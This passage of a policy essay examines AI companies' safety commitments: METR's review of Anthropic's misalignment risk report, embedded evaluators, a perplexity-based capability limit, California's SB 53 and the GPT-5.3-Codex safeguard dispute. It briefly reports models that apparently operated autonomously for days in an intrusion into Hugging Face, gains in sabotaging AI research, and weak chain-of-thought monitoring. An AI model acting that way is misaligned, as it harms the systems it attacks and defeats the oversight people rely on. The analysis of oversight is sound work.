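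The company did publish one comparison, which found that responses fell short of the desired behavior 65% to 80% less often after it changed its model with help from more than 170 clinicians. This supports part of Altman's claim, but it measures how well ChatGPT answers a person in distress, not whether fewer people become distressed or whether those who do are better off.

OpenAI postponed the introduction of erotica from that December to 2026, saying it wanted to improve its system for estimating users' ages. In March the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved the plan indefinitely. The delay counts somewhat in OpenAI's favor, because the company had attached a condition about age and waited when it could not meet it. The condition about mental health had no comparable test, so OpenAI could declare it met in October 2025 without ever having said what meeting it would involve.

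### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the reasons

An outside expert can judge a safety claim without having any power over the decision. In a risk report covering the period to July 2026, Anthropic argued that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend. METR examined this claim in its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on October 20. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, but it thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or its training of the models' values.

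The reason matters because capabilities change. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model to be capable of causing one, to be misaligned, and to get past the company's safeguards. The chances at two companies, using invented numbers, might be as follows.

| | Capable | Misaligned | Gets past safeguards | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A today | 2% | 20% | 50% | 0.2% |
| Company B today | 50% | 20% | 2% | 0.2% |
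| Company A's next model | 80% | 20% | 50% | 8% |
| Company B's next model | 80% | 20% | 2% | 0.32% |

Both companies can truthfully call today's risk low, but Company B's assurance will mostly still hold when its next model arrives, while Company A's will not. METR's review suggests that Anthropic was closer to Company A, so the review's finding for July is weak evidence about the much stronger models that Anthropic's staff were worrying about in November.

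METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A company may have a good reason to withhold examples of failed monitoring, since they could help someone evade it, but here the public report gave readers too favorable an impression. Readers learned this only because an outsider had seen the withheld examples.

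Anthropic deserves credit for showing METR evidence that hurt its case, but the outside review has no formal effect on the decision it examines. Under the compulsory procedure in Anthropic's policy, reviewers receive the report within a week of its submission to the board and the Trust, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. By then, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have already approved the report. Anthropic says it will try to move the review earlier, so that the board and the Trust have it when they consider the report.

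### Evaluators inside the companies

Both companies have since let evaluators work inside them. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff the kind of access its employees have. The company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and have more limited rights to publish.

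OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the group to delay publication.

These terms are better for evaluators in one respect than OpenAI's 2019 contracts for GPT-2, which required partners to get the company's written approval before publishing anything. But OpenAI could refuse approval only on safety grounds, while "confidential" is broader and can cover trade secrets and possibly facts that are merely embarrassing. An evaluator can reduce this problem by stating publicly whether a redaction affects its conclusions. Anthropic's policy already asks outside reviewers to do this when they disagree with the company's report.

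An agreed scope may restrict an evaluator more than a redaction does. Readers can see that a passage is missing from a report, but if OpenAI keeps a project outside an evaluator's scope, the evaluator may never learn that there was anything to report. Employee-like access is valuable because someone who can read internal discussions may notice a problem that nobody asked about, such as the message board that OpenAI's agents were using.

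Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison fits their access better than their power, because a bank examiner reports to a regulator that can fine the bank or restrict its business, whereas METR can only publish its findings and hope that customers, employees or lawmakers act on them. The companies also invited the evaluators, who have some reason to be tactful if they want to be invited back. METR was not especially tactful in its review of Anthropic, which is encouraging, but one review does not establish how evaluators will behave when a finding would stop a profitable release.

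Two of Anthropic's promises in Appendix A depend on how its safeguards compare with its competitors', and Anthropic admits that it will often not know. Because METR has a position inside both companies, it may soon be able to make part of that comparison. It presumably cannot pass one company's secrets to the other, but both could authorize it to publish a judgment about which has the stronger protections.

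### A limit measured by perplexity

Some of these disputes would be easier to settle if the condition were a number. On November 30, 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

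The yardstick they suggested came from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For a passage of N words, it is

exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln *pᵢ*),

where *pᵢ* is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. If the model gives the right word a probability of 1/2 every time, its perplexity is 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely words. A model that gives the right word a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4. Lower scores are better. In practice, models predict fragments of words, so laboratories would have to agree on how to divide the text as well as on which text to use.

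Perplexity has advantages over the judgments in most frameworks. An evaluator with access to a model can measure it with little compute, and it usually improves smoothly as developers train larger models on more data, so a laboratory can roughly predict when perplexity will reach a limit. It also does not depend on whether anyone thought to test for a particular danger.

Kaplan replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought it would push laboratories toward more reinforcement learning.

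Cheating would be easy. Companies usually manipulate a test to make a model look better, but under a limit they would want it to look worse. A developer could make a model less confident without changing which word it ranks first. If the right word's probability fell from 1/2 to 1/4, the perplexity would double from 2 to 4, although the model would still choose the same word. An inspector could correct for a trick this crude, but subtler ones would be harder to detect.

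Kaplan's point about reinforcement learning is more serious because a company could use this kind of training without cheating. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking or research while barely changing its ability to predict ordinary text. A laboratory that had reached the limit could therefore shift its computing power from improving text prediction to reinforcement learning, and its models could become more dangerous while their perplexity stayed the same.

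There is also no obvious perplexity score at which a model becomes more capable than people. Language models became better than humans at predicting the next word years ago, when they were still much worse at most useful work. The companies would have to base the limits on what models with a given score can do, and revise them as training methods improved. As a competitor, Anthropic has reasons to resist a limit based on OpenAI's preferred measure, but these objections do not depend on its motives.

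A better trigger might combine perplexity with the computing power used for reinforcement learning and tests of specific dangers, and apply as soon as any of these measures crossed its threshold. A company would find it harder to game all of them at once. But this trigger would determine only when a laboratory has to show that its safeguards are adequate, and somebody would still have to judge whether they are. An outside evaluator could do this if the laboratories gave it the power to withhold approval, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has given to METR.

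## When the law holds a company to its own wording

An evaluator such as METR can publish an unwelcome finding about a company but cannot fine it, as California can. Since January 2026, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, has required the largest AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. The legislature attached penalties to these frameworks instead of writing its own safety standards, so the exact wording of a clause can now decide whether a company has broken the law.

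### What SB 53 requires

SB 53's main duties apply to a "large frontier developer", a company that trains models with more than 10^26 computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The company must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and must "implement" and "comply with" it. The law defines catastrophic risk by harms such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

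The framework has to describe the company's approach to ten topics, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its use of outside testers and the risks of using its models internally. SB 53 does not set those thresholds or a minimum amount of outside testing, so a company can comply by making weak commitments and meeting them.

A company may also change its framework at any time. If it makes a "material modification", it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. As Zhu points out, SB 53 does not define "material". It also sets no standard for the justification. A company could apparently change a rule, release a model under the new version and explain the change up to a month later.

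SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, about how a company manages that risk, and about whether a large developer follows its framework. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. Under contract law, some promisors must only be honest while others must also be reasonable, and the legislature chose the stricter test here. The exemption covers only statements, so the statute's text contains no similar defense for a company that honestly misreads its own framework and breaks it as a result.

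The penalty depends on how serious the violation is, up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can sue for it. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists amendments that cut the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exception.

For companies of this size, the fine is small. Suppose a company would earn $20 million by releasing a model a week early, and thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the state will fine it the maximum of $1 million for a single violation. The expected fine is $250,000, far less than the company would earn. If SB 53 deters companies, it is probably mostly because a lawsuit would embarrass them.

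### Qualifiers in the rules themselves

SB 53 contains clauses much like those in the companies' own documents. A large developer must review its framework every year and update it "as appropriate". It must send the state a summary of its internal-use risk assessments every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" that it specifies itself.

California's redaction clause is better than the voluntary versions. A company may withhold parts of a document to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. But it must describe and justify each redaction as far as the need for secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years. An investigator could later compare the stated reason with the redacted passage. Under the Seoul commitments, a company can withhold information without saying whether its reason is safety or commercial interest.

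In the EU, companies that sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must maintain a safety and security framework and send every update to the AI Office, the EU's regulator for such models, whatever they tell the public about it. The Code also has its own qualifiers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with the Californian and European rules, says that OpenAI will consider every six months whether to update its risk reports on its most capable models. It will not consider an update necessary if, among other things, a model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under an appendix to the Code.

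In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an essay presenting the work of the AI watchdog group the Midas Project, Gallagher writes that New York's RAISE Act takes the same approach as SB 53. The act requires frontier companies to publish and follow safety frameworks, but leaves most of the frameworks' substance to the companies.

### Reading one clause: GPT-5.3-Codex

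The first public dispute over compliance with SB 53 began about five weeks after the law took effect. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had treated as "High" risk in cybersecurity. The Midas Project said this rating required safeguards against misalignment, which OpenAI had not put in place. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also act on their own for long periods.

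The disputed clause is in a table in the Preparedness Framework. The cybersecurity row for "High" has three columns.

| Column | Contents, in brief |
|---|---|
| Capability | The model removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking |
| Risk | Malicious users could carry out more attacks. "In conjunction with" long-range autonomy, a model that could bypass OpenAI's own controls could also undermine its ability to manage every other risk |
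| Safeguards | Security controls, protection against misuse for external deployment, protection against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment, and work on cyberdefense |

For large-scale internal deployment, the disputed item requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" and does not mention autonomy. The words "in conjunction with" appear only in the risk column.

A note in OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says the company had "recently realized" its wording was ambiguous. OpenAI says it had meant to require the safeguards only when a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, and that it would clarify this in future versions.

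A sensible argument supports this reading. Each safeguard in the row presumably addresses a risk in the same row, and the only risk there that involves a misaligned model also involves autonomy. If a model cannot act alone for long, protecting against its misalignment may accomplish little. The column's heading also describes its contents as "guidelines".

But the Midas Project's reading fits the text better. Two items in the safeguards column have conditions, one for external deployment and one for large-scale internal deployment, so OpenAI could easily have added a condition for autonomy. A separate table in the framework already suggests requiring a report on misalignment safeguards when a model has long-range autonomy and is rated High in any category. The cybersecurity item would add very little if it also applied only to autonomous models.

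The framework also lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims a company could use to show that its protection against a misaligned model is adequate. This suggests that a lack of autonomy is a way to meet the requirement, not a reason to skip it. On that reading, OpenAI would have had to document its case that GPT-5.3-Codex was too limited to cause this kind of harm.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an independent commentary written before the dispute, interpreted the clause much as the Midas Project did, but added "probably". So the ambiguity was there before OpenAI raised it in February. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group that had sponsored SB 53, wrote, however, that the clause "doesn't look ambiguous to me" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

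### Was the model autonomous?

Even on OpenAI's reading, the company had to know whether the model had long-range autonomy. It acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust test for this and relied on proxies. A spokesperson told Nolan that the proxies showed no such capability and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed.

Some outside evidence supports OpenAI. Irregular, a security company, tested the model, and its *Model Evaluation* reports that the model finished none of a set of multi-stage hacking scenarios. The model often found a plausible way in, but lost track of its reasoning across stages or failed to adapt when an early assumption proved wrong.

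Other results in OpenAI's system card suggest the opposite. The model completed 80% of the company's simulated network attacks, up from 53% for its predecessor, and OpenAI wrote that the model's behavior suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". Testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) saw it make new findings after tens of hours of work. Apollo Research found that it was better than earlier models at sabotaging AI research, and warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments based on a model's inability to do harm.

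OpenAI was also less cautious about long-range autonomy than about cybersecurity. It rated the model High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out. Given the state of its tests, it could not confidently rule out long-range autonomy either, but it assumed the model lacked that capability. If it had been as cautious about autonomy, the safeguards would have been required under either reading.

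OpenAI had been monitoring its internal use of Codex models for five months, and thought the results suggested a low tendency toward misalignment. But it reviewed the activity only afterward, and acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a formal report on the risks of internal deployment. So on the better reading of the clause, OpenAI probably did not do what its framework required. A claim that it misled the public would be weaker, because it disclosed its interpretation and the limits of its monitoring on the day of the release.

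California has not publicly settled the question. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but could not confirm or deny an investigation. In September, Not For Private Gain still described the violation as something that "some have claimed" and mentioned no action by the state. No ruling establishes whether companies may resolve an ambiguity in their own favor after a model is ready.

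The argument returned in July, after the intrusion into Hugging Face. The models involved had reportedly operated on their own for days, so OpenAI could no longer easily claim that its models lacked long-range autonomy. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, asking where the safeguards were now. OpenAI later acknowledged that its chain-of-thought monitors had not run on the tests in question. It could still argue that a security test is not a "large-scale internal deployment", so the limits of that term matter too.

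Johnston also thought the models had reached the "Critical" level, but he pointed out that one way to qualify requires a model to exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws used against Hugging Face may not have included the most severe kind. Under the framework, a model can also qualify by planning and executing a novel attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal, a condition that does not mention severity. OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether it thought the models met either condition. It said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish a technical report.

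### A second framework with fewer promises

On May 28, 2026, between the two disputes, OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework. In it, OpenAI designates the document as its framework under SB 53. OpenAI is therefore legally required to comply with it, while the Preparedness Framework remains a voluntary policy. The two documents differ on several important points.

| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
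|---|---|---|
| The most dangerous level of hacking ability | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguard standards | Same definition, now called Tier 3, but no explicit halt. OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable |
| Outside testing | OpenAI "will work with third parties" if it thinks a release warrants this and suitable testing is available | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" from experts |
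| Misalignment safeguards for internal use at the High cyber level | Required, subject to the dispute over autonomy | No equivalent clause |

The Frontier Governance Framework, which the state can now enforce most directly, therefore lacks the clause at issue in February. When OpenAI paused only some of its work on Astra in August, critics could ask whether it had followed the Preparedness Framework's instruction to halt, but the Frontier Governance Framework contains no such instruction.

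Not For Private Gain calls the new document "watered-down" and says it casts serious doubt on OpenAI's commitment to the practices it leaves out. The comparison is a little one-sided. The new framework covers risks from manipulation, which OpenAI had removed from the Preparedness Framework, though its approach to them is still exploratory. It also covers much smaller disasters. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while the new one uses figures close to California's. The old promise of outside testing already depended on OpenAI's judgment.

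When it published the new framework, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and includes practices that go beyond what the law requires, while the new document applies the relevant parts to specific legal duties. This is a reasonable way to organize a compliance program, but it also confirms that OpenAI wanted some of its promises to remain outside the law's compliance duty.

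The law may still partly cover those promises. SB 53's ban on misleading statements applies to anything a frontier developer says, in any document, about how it manages catastrophic risk. If OpenAI claimed to be following the Preparedness Framework knowing it was not, the attorney general could probably act. But the state would have to prove that the statement was misleading, and OpenAI could use the good-faith exception, which would not be available if the state accused it of breaking its legal framework.

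Anthropic had divided its commitments in the same way shortly before SB 53 took effect. It had endorsed the bill, but published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework instead of using its Responsible Scaling Policy to comply. Gallagher describes the compliance document as much thinner, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. The document's itemized changelog covers four versions up to July 2026, but Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier texts from the site that hosts the framework, so Zhu could not check the changes the company listed.

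### When the government judges for itself

Governments can also try to judge the danger directly. In early June 2026, the president signed an executive order titled "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. The order directed officials to set up a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to advanced models.

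Early access lets officials run their own tests instead of relying on a company's account. CAISI's work on GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, produced some of the best evidence about how long the model could keep working. But a company can decline to join a voluntary arrangement, and testing a model does not by itself give officials the power to stop its release. Later that month, the government used a compulsory order to suspend foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.

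OpenAI responded to the order within a day or so with *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), which proposed a national framework built on the state laws and a stronger CAISI. The plan would give one federal body more expertise. But if Congress simply copied SB 53, companies across the country would still choose most of the promises the law enforced.

State officials were more confrontational after the Hugging Face intrusion. On August 3, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and fourteen colleagues wrote to Altman, accusing OpenAI of being unable or unwilling to make its products safe. They told the company to preserve its records and not to punish whistleblowers. They also asked it to "immediately cease and desist" from internal tests that prompt its models to attempt advanced hacking, "unless and until" it showed it could run them in a controlled and responsible way.

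This is a safety qualifier written by a government. OpenAI would have to show that the tests were safe before resuming them, which reverses the usual burden of proof. But the qualifier is as vague as many of the companies' own clauses. The attorneys general did not say what evidence would satisfy them or which of the fifteen would decide. They also asked OpenAI to stop a kind of test it needs to find out how dangerous its models are. Four days later, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in Astra, a conclusion that would be hard to reach safely without testing the model's ability to hack.

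The letter was a demand, not a court order. It said that OpenAI may have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy laws, among others. It did not mention SB 53, which none of the signatories, who did not include California's attorney general, could have enforced. General laws like these have an advantage over SB 53 because a company cannot narrow them by rewriting its framework.

### Firmer or vaguer?

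Some promises are firmer now that they have legal force. Before 2026, OpenAI could have ignored a complaint like the one about GPT-5.3-Codex. Under SB 53, it had a reason to insist publicly that it had complied, and any false claim about its compliance could be a violation. The largest developers can no longer decline to publish a framework or simply abandon the one they have.

The same pressure gives companies a reason to promise less, because precise promises are the easiest to enforce and so the riskiest to put in a legal document. In August 2025, xAI set its 50% limit on dishonest answers in the MASK test. One week later, according to Gallagher, it released a coding model that scored 71.9% and argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. SB 53 had not yet taken effect, but a similar release in 2026 could have led to a penalty. xAI dropped the limit that June without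 explanation. The law may have had nothing to do with it, but a cautious lawyer would have recommended the change.

It is a little surprising that a maximum fine of $1 million could have this effect on companies worth hundreds of billions. The companies may care more about the publicity from a violation than the fine, or they may expect the penalties to rise. Two of the companies with the most detailed policies wrote separate, less demanding documents for the law. So far, the law seems to have made the minimum commitments firmer while leaving the most important promises, such as OpenAI's promise to halt, mostly voluntary.

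If a legislature made every published safety commitment binding, companies would have a strong reason to withdraw their voluntary frameworks or fill them with unenforceable wording. The public would lose documents that are useful even when they are not law. Without the Preparedness Framework, for example, critics could hardly have challenged OpenAI's treatment of Astra.

The alternative is for someone other than the companies to set minimum standards. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, argues that the technology is changing too quickly for lawmakers to set them well, and that it may be a strength that SB 53 prescribes little. Gallagher partly agrees, but objects to leaving the standards to the companies. She points to American accounting, in which an expert nonprofit board writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees it. A similar system could revise technical rules faster than a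 legislature, though it would need experts who do not depend on the companies for work.

OpenAI has asked for more specific duties. In August, after lobbying against SB 53 the year before, it urged California to require companies to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to strengthen their security throughout development. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, says the protections could create a "moat" against smaller rivals but might also be necessary. OpenAI had already paid for much of this work after the Hugging Face intrusion, so the rule would cost it less than it would cost a competitor starting from nothing. The concern about smaller rivals is weaker as long as the new duties apply only to companies with more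 than $500 million in revenue.

A duty to monitor would also be easier to enforce than a company's own framework. If such a duty had existed in February, California could have asked whether OpenAI's monitoring of GPT-5.3-Codex met the legal standard, without first deciding what OpenAI meant by one line in a table.
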